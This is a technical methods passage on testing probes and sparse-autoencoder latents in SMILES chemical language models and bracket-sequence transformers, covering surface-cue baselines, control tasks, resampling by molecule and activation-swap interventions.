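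A ring-state score that declines in the upper layers of a chemical model could have the same cause. The network may be dropping the token's identity while keeping the ring state. Karnysheva and colleagues found that pre-training slightly lowered scores for aromatic rings in the upper layers. A loss of letter counts could explain this, so the test would be worth repeating with token counts as $B$.

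If $B$ contains the token, position and previous tokens, the score measures what the activation adds to those cues. If $B$ contains prefix counts, every network scores zero on nesting depth, for the same reason as before. $B$ can even be the activation of an untrained network at the same position, and the score then measures what training adds. However, a linear probe can only add up the cues in $B$. If ring bonds are usually open late in the string at `N` but early at `O`, a network that merely combines token and position will score above zero unless $B$ also contains the products of token and position.

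### Testing on tokens and lengths the probe never saw

If a network stores ring state the same way for every atom and digit, a probe for ring state should keep working on tokens missing from its training set. Researchers can test this by training the probe on strings that use only ring digit 1 and scoring it at the same kinds of atoms on strings that use only digit 2. A probe that succeeds must be reading something common to both digits, so it can't be relying on a count of `1`s.

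Failure on a new digit is harder to interpret. A network might have one direction for "bond 1 is open" and another for "bond 2 is open". A probe trained with digit 1 would learn the first direction and perform at chance on digit 2, even though the network represents which bond is open, a detail the label leaves out. Fitting a new probe on the digit-2 strings shows whether the information is present in another direction. The network may also be unfamiliar with the new digit. In datasets where the software always uses the lowest free digit, a ring bond labelled 7 is rare, and a 7 with no lower digit before it may never occur.

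Training a probe on carbon and testing it on nitrogen shifts its score by the same amount at every `N`, because the starting vectors of `C` and `N` differ. This may put all the nitrogens on one side of the cut-off even if the probe ranks them perfectly. The shift doesn't affect AUC, and subtracting each token's mean activation mostly removes it without using any nitrogen labels. Training on uppercase carbon and testing on lowercase carbon works the same way and checks the aromatic cue more directly.

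Transfer between carbon and nitrogen does little to rule out counting, because a depth probe that subtracts closing parentheses from opening ones will be equally accurate at both atoms. The test rules out a lookup of atom symbols, but the probe may still depend on any cue that works the same way for both.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head to predict the next token in strings with 20 bracket types, then probed them for nesting depth and for the most recent bracket still open. To test whether the probes transferred to longer strings, they trained them on strings of at most 64 tokens and tested them on strings of at least 128. They tested transfer to deeper nesting separately, training on depths up to 4 and testing on strings reaching depth 8 or more.

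| Test strings | Depth: correlation with true depth | Depth: R² | Most recent open bracket: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training strings | 0.67 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Longer | 0.18 | −2.20 | 100% |
| More deeply nested | 0.38 | −1.00 | 100% |

A negative R² means that the probe's predictions were worse than always predicting the average depth of the test strings. The correlations stayed positive, so the probe preserved some of the order of the depths but got their size wrong. On all three sets, the networks chose the right closing bracket at least 99.4% of the time when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back, so the probe's poor depth predictions don't show that the networks failed on longer strings.

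One possible cause is the averaging described earlier, whose output for a given depth shrinks as the string gets longer. Sharma and colleagues didn't test this, though attention in their first layer was spread widely over the string. The depth probe was also mediocre on familiar strings, so it is weak evidence about how networks store depth. The probe for the open bracket is more convincing because it transferred perfectly, with no sign that it relied on a cue limited to short or shallow strings.

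### Why random labels for each token say little

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another check, which is still common. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For parts of speech, "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a preposition. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe is nearly as accurate on the random labels, it can memorise words, and much of its accuracy on the real task may come from memorisation.

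Comparing a probe's accuracy on real and random labels is informative in English because English has far more words than an activation has entries. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of parts of speech and 71.2% of random labels right, a difference (selectivity) of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on parts of speech (97.3%) but got 92.8% of the random labels right, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

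A character-level SMILES model may have about 50 tokens and 64 dimensions, and Sharma and colleagues' bracket models have 42 tokens and 64 dimensions. With fewer tokens than dimensions, a linear probe can act as a lookup table and fit almost any random labels. Unless the layers have largely erased the token, the control accuracy will be close to 100%. A ring-state probe can't score higher than that, and any error makes its selectivity negative. The invented examples below show this with random labels split evenly between two values.

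| What a linear probe can read from the activation | Ring state accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token only | 95% | 100% | −5 |
| Token and a slightly imperfect ring state | 98% | 100% | −2 |
| Token and a perfect ring state | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Perfect ring state without the token | 100% | 50% | 50 |

The last two networks track rings equally well, but their selectivity differs by 50 points. In this setting, selectivity mostly measures whether the token is still readable. It would be a misreading to take the third row's low selectivity as a sign that the probe may have exploited spurious features, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents low selectivity that way.

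That advice, from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is more reasonable for large vocabularies. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, gave each distinct word a random part of speech. Even there, the control score depends on more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probed network had random weights. Hewitt and Liang found negative selectivity on a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on, where a probe with a hidden layer got 92.3% on the task and 93.0% on its control.

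A better control for SMILES uses random labels that vary within a token. The simplest way to make them is to shuffle the real labels among positions with the same token. If 98% of `c`s were labelled as having an open ring bond before the shuffle, 98% still are, but which ones have that label is now random. On new strings, a probe trained on these labels can beat the token lookup only by chance. The gap between the real and shuffled scores reflects information beyond the token. On the training strings, any accuracy above the lookup shows how much the probe can memorise.

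Jiang instead gave each string the whole sequence of labels from another string, which preserves the link between position and label. For nesting depth, the control probes scored between 24.2% and 24.3%, almost exactly the position baseline, while the real probes reached 100%. But this shuffle breaks the link between token and label, so the gap still includes any accuracy that comes from the token's identity. Shuffling labels within groups that share both token and approximate position would preserve both links.

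To test whether the probe can learn arbitrary rules about context, the researcher can instead assign a random label to each pair of previous and current tokens. A vocabulary of fifty tokens has 2,500 possible pairs, far more than a linear probe in 64 dimensions can label arbitrarily. But some pairs are much more common than others in real strings, so a probe may still score well by fitting the common ones. The researcher therefore has to measure the control accuracy.

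### How powerful should the probe be?

Hewitt and Liang favour probes that can't memorise much. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most accurate probe available, whatever its size, because a weaker one underestimates the information in the activations. They also object that a lookup table solves control tasks almost perfectly, so high selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising.

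Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of their argument. If every activation is unique, a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the whole sentence from any one of them, and the network can't add information that the sentence lacked. For SMILES, this would mean that an untrained network whose activations are all different contains the ring state as fully as a trained one does. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but leave open how to define ease of extraction.

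Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, and then retrain on everything sent so far, repeating until all the labels are sent. A probe that learns from few examples needs fewer bits in total.

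On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers got 93.7% of real part-of-speech labels right and 96.3% of random labels, so selectivity was negative. By Voita and Titov's measure, encoding the real labels took 173,000 bits and the random ones 302,000, so it favored the real labels even though accuracy was higher on the random ones. The measure would not make per-token random labels a useful control in SMILES, because a probe needs few examples to learn 50 arbitrary labels. It would be more useful for comparing the trained and untrained networks on ring state itself, as would a plot of accuracy against the number of training molecules.

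For ring state, it makes sense to start with a linear probe because a single hidden layer can turn a count of 0, 1 or 2 into the right answer. A larger probe could therefore do the step that the researcher wants to attribute to the network. It is still worth running as well, provided the researcher also uses it on the untrained network and the surface cues. Jiang compared the two kinds of probe. At the layers of most interest, a hidden layer added at most 0.75 percentage points, but it added about 6 points for nesting depth in the first layer of a Mamba network. Sharma and colleagues varied the penalty strength and the number of input dimensions, but no setting gave their depth probe a positive R² on longer or deeper strings.

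The penalty on large weights can matter more than the type of probe. In one of Jiang's tests, too strong a penalty cut accuracy at one layer from 97.8% to 41.8%. The researcher should therefore choose the penalty's strength using separate validation molecules, for both the trained and untrained networks, and check that every fit has converged.

### Splitting and resampling by molecule

Neighbouring positions in a string often have the same label and similar activations. A random split of positions therefore puts near-copies of many test positions in the training set. Jiang avoided this by splitting the strings first and then extracting positions.

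SMILES needs a stricter rule than splitting by string, because two strings for the same molecule could end up in different parts. Every string should be converted to canonical SMILES with one version of the software, and strings with the same canonical form should go in the same part. This has to happen before any rewriting or matching. The token means, any rescaling of the activations, and the probe's weights should be computed from the training part alone.

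A leak inflates the score more when the probe can memorise individual molecules. A linear probe with 768 inputs and a few hundred training molecules can do this easily, while one with 64 inputs and 100,000 training positions can memorise little. Closely related molecules in different parts of the split can also leak information, though less. If the claim is that the probe works on new kinds of ring systems, molecules with the same ring system should also be in the same part.

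Confidence intervals also have to treat the molecule as the unit. Suppose a test set has 500 molecules with 40 tokens each, and the probe is right at 90% of the 20,000 positions. If the positions were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±0.4 percentage points. If errors within a molecule have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (40 - 1) \times 0.2 = 8.8$$

and the interval widens to about ±1.2 points. An improvement of one point over a baseline could look secure under the first calculation and doubtful under the second.

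A program can compute the interval without estimating the correlation. It draws 500 molecules at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and takes all positions and spellings of each one drawn. It then recalculates the final score, including any average over tokens, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of these scores is the interval. To compare a probe with a baseline, or a trained network with an untrained one, the program should score both on the same draw and record the difference, because molecules that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

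These intervals reflect variation in the choice of test molecules but not variation between training runs. Jiang's 96% for the type of the open bracket is an average over four training runs, with a standard deviation of almost 6 points. Resampling from a single run would not have revealed that spread. Published chemical models usually come as a single trained network, so a result about one may not hold for others trained the same way.

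## Telling a symbol detector from a structural feature in sparse autoencoders

Shortcuts are an obvious worry with probes, because the researcher chooses the label, but they can also arise in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are trained without labels. A latent that follows ring state is not enough to show that the network itself represents rings. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, and an activation usually still contains its token's embedding. A latent that fires on one common symbol and restores that symbol's embedding removes a good part of the reconstruction error. Many latents therefore become symbol detectors, and a symbol detector correlates with any state that tends to occur with its symbol.

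Suppose a latent fires at every lowercase `c` and nowhere else. The 28 tokens of benzimidazole, acetic acid and cyclohexane then divide as follows.

| | Ring bond open | Not open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active (`c`) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Latent silent | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Total | 17 | 11 | 28 |

The correlation between the latent and ring state is

$$r = \frac{6 \times 10 - 1 \times 11}{\sqrt{7 \times 21 \times 17 \times 11}} \approx 0.30$$

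The same latent would reach 0.72 on benzene and acetic acid alone, so the choice of molecules can more than double the correlation. Staying silent at certain symbols can also raise a latent's correlation. A latent that fires at everything except `O`, `=` and parentheses depends only on the current token, yet it is active at all 17 open positions and at 6 of the other 11, for a correlation of 0.58.

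### Tests for a single latent

The table gives five tests and the results to expect from four idealised latents. All five need only saved activations.

| Test | `c` detector | Position latent on `C` | Latent for "bond 1 is open" | Ring-state latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tokens activate it? | `c` | `C` | many | many |
| Within one token, does it separate open from not open? | no | partly, through position | yes, if the open bond is 1 | yes |
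| Within one token and one ring state, does it follow position? | no | yes | no | no |
| Does it differ between matched positions? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Does it respond in the same way when the open digit changes from 1 to 2? | yes | yes | no | yes |

For the first test, broad types of token are too coarse. Kenneth and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,072 latents, 128 of them active at a time, on five of MolFormer's layers. They sorted tokens into atoms, bonds, branches, ring digits and the dots between fragments. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's active positions that hold type $t$, its dominance is

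$$D = \sum_t p_t^2$$

A latent that fires on one type scores 1, and one spread evenly over all five scores 0.2. At 0.6 or above, the latent takes the name of its most common type, and below that it counts as "multiple". (The paper's appendix prints the formula as $1 - \sum p_t^2$. That would give a latent with a single type a score of 0, so the classification presumably used the version above.)

On the 28 tokens, the `c` detector has a dominance of 1. A perfect ring-state latent would be active at 13 atoms and four digits, so its dominance would be 0.64. Both would count as atom latents, so the finding that nearly half the latents up to layer 9 prefer atoms doesn't show how many of them detect symbols.

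Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used exact tokens instead. They computed the entropy $-\sum_v q_v \log q_v$ over each latent's strongest examples, where $q_v$ is token $v$'s share of the latent's total activation. Over the 28 tokens, the entropy is 0 bits for the `c` detector, 2.3 bits for a ring-state latent that fires at constant strength, and 2.8 bits for a latent that is always on. High entropy rules out a single-symbol detector but little else.

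The second test uses the within-token AUC described earlier. An SAE latent is exactly zero at most positions, and AUC counts ties as half. So a latent that fires at 10% of the `C`s inside an open ring bond, and at no other `C`, has an AUC of only 0.55, even though a ring bond is open every time it fires. Precision (how often a ring bond is open when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when a ring bond is open) describe such a latent better.

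The closing-parenthesis latent mentioned earlier, MolFormer's L6/f/963 (latent 963 in layer 6), is a good case for the third test. Its activity had an average rank correlation of −0.99 with position, although its active tokens alone would suggest that it marks the end of a branch. Kenneth and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each molecule with at least three active tokens, then averaged the results. They count a latent as a position latent if the absolute value of this average is at least 0.6.

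The average may overstate how regular the latent is. With only three or four active tokens, perfect rank correlations are common. The averaging used Fisher's transformation, which makes a perfect correlation infinite unless the program caps it, and the paper doesn't report the cap. With a cap of 0.99999, a latent with a correlation of −1 in half the molecules and 0 in the rest would average −0.996, so a median would be safer.

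Rank correlation can't separate position from counting either. Within one string, each later `)` always has a higher count of `)`s so far, so position and count have identical ranks. Comparing two spellings of 2-methylheptane, `CC(C)CCCCC` and `CCCCCC(C)C`, can separate them. Each has ten tokens and a single `)`, at token 5 in the first and token 9 in the second. A latent that follows position should respond differently at these two `)`s, while one that counts closing parentheses should respond the same.

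The two spellings of pentylcyclohexane work well for the fourth test. The relevant difference is the latent's activation at token 5 of `C1CCCCC1CCCCC` minus its activation at token 5 of `CCCCCC1CCCCC1`. This difference is zero for any latent that depends only on token, position and string length. For a ring-state latent, it is positive at token 5, and the same subtraction at token 11 gives a negative value.

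The fifth test compares `C1CC1CC1CC1` with `C1CC1CC2CC2`, which differ only in the label of the second ring. A latent that is active inside that ring in the first string but not in the second may track only ring bonds labelled 1. That is still a structural feature, but a narrower one than "any ring bond open".

Sometimes no latent passes. The SAE may have split ring state among several latents, such as one for `C` and another for `c`, and a small probe on a group of latents can still recover it. The SAE may also have missed ring state altogether. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all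 the recovered features were among the most frequent. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the variable.

The token-level tests also need an SAE trained on per-token vectors. In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) trained theirs on a single vector per molecule, so its latents can't be sorted by token. The useful checks for such latents are comparing them with token counts and testing them on pairs of molecules whose strings contain the same symbols.

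### Picking the best of thousands of latents

Most researchers find a candidate by computing every latent's correlation with the label and keeping the latent with the highest. If 500 latents are unrelated to a molecular property and to one another, the strongest of their correlations on 100 molecules will typically be about 0.32, slightly above the `c` detector's 0.30. With 3,072 latents, it will be about 0.36. Choosing the latent on one set of molecules and reporting its correlation on another avoids this inflation. Shuffling the labels between molecules and repeating the whole search shows how high a correlation can arise by chance.

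With 10,000 molecules, the best of 3,072 unrelated latents reaches a correlation of only about 0.04 with the label, so chance is no longer the main problem. The main problem is that a large SAE contains detectors for many symbols and positions, and the search picks whichever one best matches the label. Its correlation will hold on new molecules because the surface cue still predicts the label there, so held-out data won't reveal the mistake. The chosen latent still has to go through the five tests.

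Kenneth and colleagues matched latents to nearly 5,000 chemical patterns, such as a chlorine atom or the central nitrogen of an azide. For each pattern, they shortlisted 64 latents and tried seven activation thresholds, for up to 2.2 million combinations. They kept pairs with an F1 of at least 0.5 on about 250,000 molecules. They then scored those pairs again on another 250,000, which was a good way to check the selection.

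An F1 threshold of 0.5 is strict for a rare pattern but lenient for a common label. On the 28 tokens, the `c` detector scores exactly 0.5 for ring state, while a latent that fires everywhere scores 0.76. Ring state wasn't among their patterns, but anyone applying the threshold to it should first check what a constant latent scores.

Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues also use selection in a measure they call monosemanticity, in the 2026 version of *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*. For each latent, they took its largest absolute correlation with any of 36 molecular properties, then averaged these maxima over all active latents. In an early layer of a model with 32 million parameters, this average rose from 0.24 to 0.33 during training.

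The largest of 36 correlations is above zero even for noise, though Balaji and colleagues used about 21,000 molecules, which should keep this effect small. String length is a bigger concern. They summarised each latent by its highest activation anywhere in the molecule, and a longer string offers more chances of a high value. The properties include molecular weight, and heavier molecules have longer strings, so a latent may correlate with weight only because of string length. They also caution that the measure reflects alignment with the chosen properties and doesn't establish that a latent encodes a single concept.

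### Latents that avoid a symbol

Some of MolFormer's latents have the silent-symbol pattern described at the start of this section. Kenneth and colleagues call a latent "anything-but-X" if it is active at 20% or more of the tokens in an average molecule and silent at 90% or more of the occurrences of some token. For example, L6/f/2863 fires on most tokens but almost never on carbon, and L12/f/876 fires on nearly anything except parentheses.

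The purpose of these latents is unclear, and Kenneth and colleagues suggest that they may be a by-product of a small SAE. They are easy to mistake for ring-state features because their strongest examples include many different tokens, which suggests something more abstract than a symbol. Listing the tokens on which a latent is inactive is a quick way to identify them.

### Rewritten and broken strings

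Kenneth and colleagues used the same SAEs to find that, surprisingly, valid but non-canonical strings disturb MolFormer more than invalid ones. They rewrote 20,000 canonical strings in up to five other atom orders each, and made about 300,000 invalid strings with one, two or four errors each, such as an unclosed ring or an unmatched parenthesis. They represented every string by the highest activation of each latent and compared each altered string with its original.

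Their explanation is that a broken string mostly keeps the canonical order of tokens, while a new atom order shuffles it. This is plausible, and it means the comparison partly measures how much of the string moved, so it doesn't show that the model is largely insensitive to validity. An edit-distance baseline and an untrained MolFormer would show how much of the gap depends on learning.

The shift rules out the possibility that the network's latents only detect atom symbols. A pure `O` detector has the same highest activation in any atom order, so reordering would hardly affect such a network. In the early layers, most of the strongly shifted latents were position latents, including one in layer 1 that weakened when the first token changed from `C` to `N`. From layer 6 onwards, most of the strongly shifted latents were unrelated to position.

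Kenneth and colleagues suspected that the disturbance spreads from the early position latents. They tested this on 21,545 pairs of canonical and non-canonical strings of equal length by running the non-canonical string with its position latents set to their values from the canonical one. Replacing the values in layers 1 and 3 greatly reduced the number of other latents that shifted strongly in layers 9 and 12. When they also replaced the values in layer 6, only one other latent shifted strongly in layer 9, and none did in layer 12. However, replacing the values in layer 1 alone sharply increased the number in layer 3.

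Copying canonical values into any large group of latents would push the network towards its canonical state. The test doesn't include a run that copies the same number of other latents, so it supports their account but doesn't show that position is what matters.

### Chemical context in the later layers

Kenneth and colleagues argue that MolFormer's latents progress from symbols towards chemistry. Latents that match a single kind of atom are followed by latents that match an atom within a particular group, especially in layers 6 and 9. For instance, acids and amides seem to share a latent for the C=O pair, combined with a latent for C–O in acids or C–N in amides. Latents for whole substructures show no clear trend, and Kenneth and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may learn the contexts of SMILES syntax more than all structural contexts.

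A latent that seems to detect carbonyl oxygens may only detect an `O` after `=`, since that is how SMILES usually writes them. Acetamide can help separate the two because it can be written as `CC(=O)N`, `NC(C)=O` or `O=C(C)N`, where the same oxygen follows `(=`, follows `)=`, and comes first, respectively. A latent that fires on this oxygen equally in all three strings depends on more than the preceding tokens. Unequal firing would be harder to interpret, because MolFormer performs badly on non-canonical strings.

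Their other evidence is that the latents help predict drug properties. Of 21 tasks, including gut absorption and toxicity, linear models on SAE latents did best on 16, ahead of MolFormer's raw activations and standard chemical fingerprints. Many margins are small. For DNA damage, the best latents scored 0.82 and the best fingerprint 0.81.

The best layer also varied by task. For solubility in water and hydration energy, the best result came from the highest activations in layer 1, where a latent can encode little beyond the symbols, their position and some of their surroundings. So good predictions on these two tasks are weak evidence that later layers encode chemical context. The evidence for layers 6 and 9 comes mainly from the pattern matches, and the most important missing control is an SAE trained on an untrained MolFormer.

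### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap and colleagues made that comparison for English text. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies also had random token vectors, while others kept the trained ones. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent identity.

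Interpretability was measured automatically. A large language model read examples of a latent's activity and wrote an explanation, then used that explanation to judge whether marked tokens in a text fit the latent. AUC measured how well it did this. In the largest model studied, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance.

A consistent identity for each token was therefore enough to produce explainable latents. "Fires on the word *the*" is easy to write and check, and it can be true of a latent in a random network. Token entropy did differ, rising through the layers of the trained models, whereas latents in the random ones mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still capture more from a trained network, and they object to treating average interpretability scores as proof of it.

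Such scores should be even easier to get on SMILES, because the explainer has less to get wrong with a vocabulary of 50 symbols. But random weights lowered the scores more clearly in the smaller Pythia models, and many chemical models are smaller still, so the scores might separate trained from untrained models well for SMILES. Either way, the comparison should use the score from the five tests, computed for the best latent in each network after the same search.

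Another control is to randomise the SAE and leave the model alone. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two language models while fixing the latents' directions or firing patterns at random values, or keeping the directions near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and 0.69 on predicting a concept from a few latents, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal SAEs. Standard benchmarks may not help much either. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* recommends dropping two metrics from the most widely used suite, including Spurious Correlation Removal.

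### Latents compared with raw activations

A sparse autoencoder might still make structure easier to read than the activations it came from. Balaji and colleagues tested this on ten common chemical groups, using 10,000 molecules and the middle layer of their 32-million-parameter model. For each molecule they averaged either the 8,192 latents or the 512 raw activation values over all tokens, then trained a logistic regression to detect the group. The latents won on seven groups. These are some of the F1 scores:

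| Group | SAE latents | Raw activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aniline | 0.986 | 0.952 | +0.034 |
| Amide | 0.993 | 0.960 | +0.033 |
| Carbonyl | 0.999 | 0.982 | +0.017 |
| Tertiary amine | 0.988 | 0.989 | −0.001 |
| Benzene | 0.991 | 0.992 | −0.001 |
| Aromatic nitrogen | 0.990 | 0.993 | −0.003 |

Both probes used the same molecules, labels, type of classifier, class weighting and cross-validation scheme, so a difference in how common each group is cannot favour one probe. This setup does not control for surface cues. Both probes could use letter case, token counts, neighbouring symbols and string length, and there was no baseline on counts or on an untrained network. The scores above 0.95 for the raw activations may therefore partly reflect how the molecules are written as strings.

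The latents also had two advantages over the raw activations that don't depend on what the latents represent. They gave the classifier 16 times as many inputs. Each latent also applies its cut-off at every token before averaging, so the other tokens in a long string can't cancel the signal from a single carbonyl. Raw activations are averaged without a cut-off. A random layer of 8,192 units with the same cut-off rule would have both advantages, so it is the obvious control.

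The latents bring no improvement for benzene and aromatic nitrogen, which are already almost completely predictable from lowercase letters. They help most with amides and anilines, which depend on which atoms are neighbours. This pattern is what we would expect if many latents respond to short runs of symbols, though tertiary amines don't fit it and the differences are small throughout.

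## Testing whether the model uses the decoded state

If a probe for ring state beats every baseline on matched positions and does badly on an untrained network, the trained network's activations contain ring state, but later layers may not use it. A later layer could compute whether bond 1 is open by attending to the ring digits again, without reading the direction that the probe found. A model uses a variable only if changing it inside the network changes the output as predicted, so the researcher has to alter activations as well as read them.

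Networks often hold information that they may not need. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) followed a 16-layer transformer as it learned to complete bracket strings. A linear probe on an early layer predicted nesting depth with an R² of 0.86 before any training, so the probe's success does not by itself show that the model uses depth. For the distance back to the most recent open bracket, R² rose from 0.03 to 0.68 during training.

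A model can also rely on activations from which probes decode the state poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the early layers, probes read the count poorly from patches that strongly affected the answer. In the last layers, probes read the count easily from patches, but replacing those activations hardly affected the answer.

### Choosing an output that depends on the state

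A model that writes SMILES from left to right offers several outputs to watch, because some next tokens are legal only in certain states.

| Next token | When it is legal | What should happen if the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| End of string | no ring bond or parenthesis open | less likely once a ring bond is open |
| `)` | depth of at least one, and not directly after `(` or a bond symbol | more likely once a parenthesis is open |
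| `1` | after an atom, in either ring state | often more likely once bond 1 is open |

The end of the string is the cleanest output for testing ring state, because a valid string can end only when no ring bond is open. A `1` is legal in both states, so its probability may change little. A `2` can be more informative if the training strings always use the lowest free digit, since it should then almost never come next when no ring bond is open.

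The test also has to score an output that the decoded variable should affect. With several bracket types, a test that scores only the choice of closing bracket can miss that a model uses depth to determine when to end the string.

### Swapping activations between matched strings

The two spellings of pentylcyclohexane from earlier make a good pair for the swap because they match at token 11. Their first eleven tokens are `C1CCCCC1CCC`, where no ring bond is open, and `CCCCCC1CCCC`, where bond 1 is open. Only the first string could end there, as propylcyclohexane.

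1. Run both strings through the model. Save the activation at token 11 after a chosen layer, and record the probability of each next token.
2. Run the open string again. At token 11, after the same layer, overwrite the activation with the one from the closed string and let the remaining layers run as usual.
3. Check whether the end of the string has become more likely, as it should if later layers use the ring state at this point.
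4. Swap in the other direction, which should make the end less likely.
5. As a control, overwrite the open string's activation with one from another open string, such as `CCCCOC1CCCC`. The output should hardly change.

To compare pairs, the researcher can take $m$, the logarithm of the probability of the end divided by the probability of another `C`, and compute

$$r = \frac{m_{\text{swapped}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

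The recipient is the string whose activation the researcher overwrites, and the donor is the string that supplies the replacement activation. In an invented example, `C` has a probability of 40% throughout, while the end-of-string token has a probability of 10% in the closed string and 0.01% in the open one. If the swap raises the end-of-string token's probability in the open string to 2%, $r$ is 0.77, which means the swap closes about three quarters of the gap on a log scale.

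The control is necessary because inserting any foreign activation may disturb the network. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) included such a control in a study of a language model that names candidate answers while it reasons. Activations from another mention of the same candidate left that candidate in place 98% of the time, and a change of equal size without a matching candidate had almost no effect. The effect of the swaps therefore depended on which candidate the inserted activations came from. It also depended on which output was measured. The swaps changed which candidate the model named next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

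A swap replaces everything at that position, including how long ago the last digit occurred. A narrower version moves only the part of the activation that lies in the probe's directions:

$$h' = h_{\text{recipient}} + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}})$$

where $P$ is the projection onto those directions. This isn't foolproof either. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues (2024), who found that such a swap can change the output by waking a pathway that the model normally leaves dormant.

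The effect of a swap also depends on the layer. After the last layer, a swap always reproduces the donor's prediction, because only that activation goes into the output. In Jiang's fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a swap one layer earlier closed 97.5% of the gap for the odd-or-even label and 98.4% for nesting depth. The other positions still held the recipient's string, so nearly everything the prediction needed was already at the final position. In an early layer, a swap may have no effect even if the model uses ring state, because later layers can still read the original digits. It is therefore best to repeat the swap at every layer.

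### Brackets that need attention but perhaps not depth

The most complete set of interventions on bracket strings comes from Sharma and colleagues. They probed their two-layer networks for depth, the most recent open bracket, and distance, which is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs. On ordinary test strings, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth but only 0.35 for distance. They also trained networks on four harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types or nesting up to 18 deep. The depth probes did better on these, with an R² between 0.71 and 0.89.

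To remove a variable, they subtracted the part of each activation that lies in the probe's directions:

$$h' = h - U U^{\top} h$$

The columns of $U$ are the depth directions, scaled to length one and at right angles to each other. Long-distance accuracy is the share of correct closing brackets among those at least ten positions after their openers. Removing the depth directions did not reduce this accuracy in the harder networks.

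In the second layer, about 98% or more of the attention from a closing bracket's position went to the matching opener, where an even spread would give it less than 2%. When Sharma and colleagues set that one attention weight to zero, long-distance accuracy in the harder networks fell by 0.967, from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Blocking a random connection instead lowered it by 0.014. That is a weak comparison, because a random connection usually carries a tiny part of the remaining 2%, but a fall this large leaves little doubt that these networks need the connection to the opener.

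They also swapped activations, using pairs that differed in the type of the matching opener. Restoring the original activation at the closing bracket's position recovered none of the correct answers before the second attention step and all of them after it. They point out that the architecture guarantees the full recovery, since no later step brings in information from other positions. The failure to recover any answers before the second attention step is more informative, because it shows that the position did not yet hold anything that could repair the answer.

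For distance, they compared the probe's directions with equally many random ones in the base network.

| Directions removed, out of 64 | Accuracy lost, distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Intervening along random directions shows that a change of this size can damage the network. Strangely, intervening along the probe's directions does less damage. A random direction overlaps a little with everything encoded in the activation, including the bracket type that the output needs, so the probe must have found directions that carry almost no information about bracket type.

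*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) offers a possible reason. In a toy transformer and in Llama-2-7B, ordinary regression probes tended to find directions along which the activations hardly vary. These probes predicted their labels well, but intervening on their directions had no effect. Regression with a penalty on large weights found directions that did change the output when the penalty was chosen by its effect under intervention. Sharma and colleagues' distance probe had only a very light penalty. Its correlation was also just 0.35, so it almost certainly missed some of the distance information.

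One of their experiments also complicates the conclusion that depth and distance go unused. Attention compares a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector from each earlier position. When they removed the probe's directions from only the queries and keys, attention to the correct opener fell by 0.78 with eight directions and by 0.89 with 32. They conclude that these directions contribute to finding the opener but are not sufficient. This experiment would also need the comparison with random directions, since removing eight random directions from the activations cut the network's accuracy by almost half.

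The location of the removal may explain the contrast. The probes were fitted to the output of the final layer, after all the attention computations. If the removal took place there too, it could not have affected the search for the opener, even if that search depends on depth.

Long-distance accuracy is also a poor output for testing depth, because it measures whether the network picks the right type of closing bracket. In these strings, depth determines whether the string can end and, at the maximum depth, requires a closing bracket to come next. A network could use depth for both and still keep its long-distance accuracy when depth is removed. Checking the probability of the end marker after the removal would be a better test.

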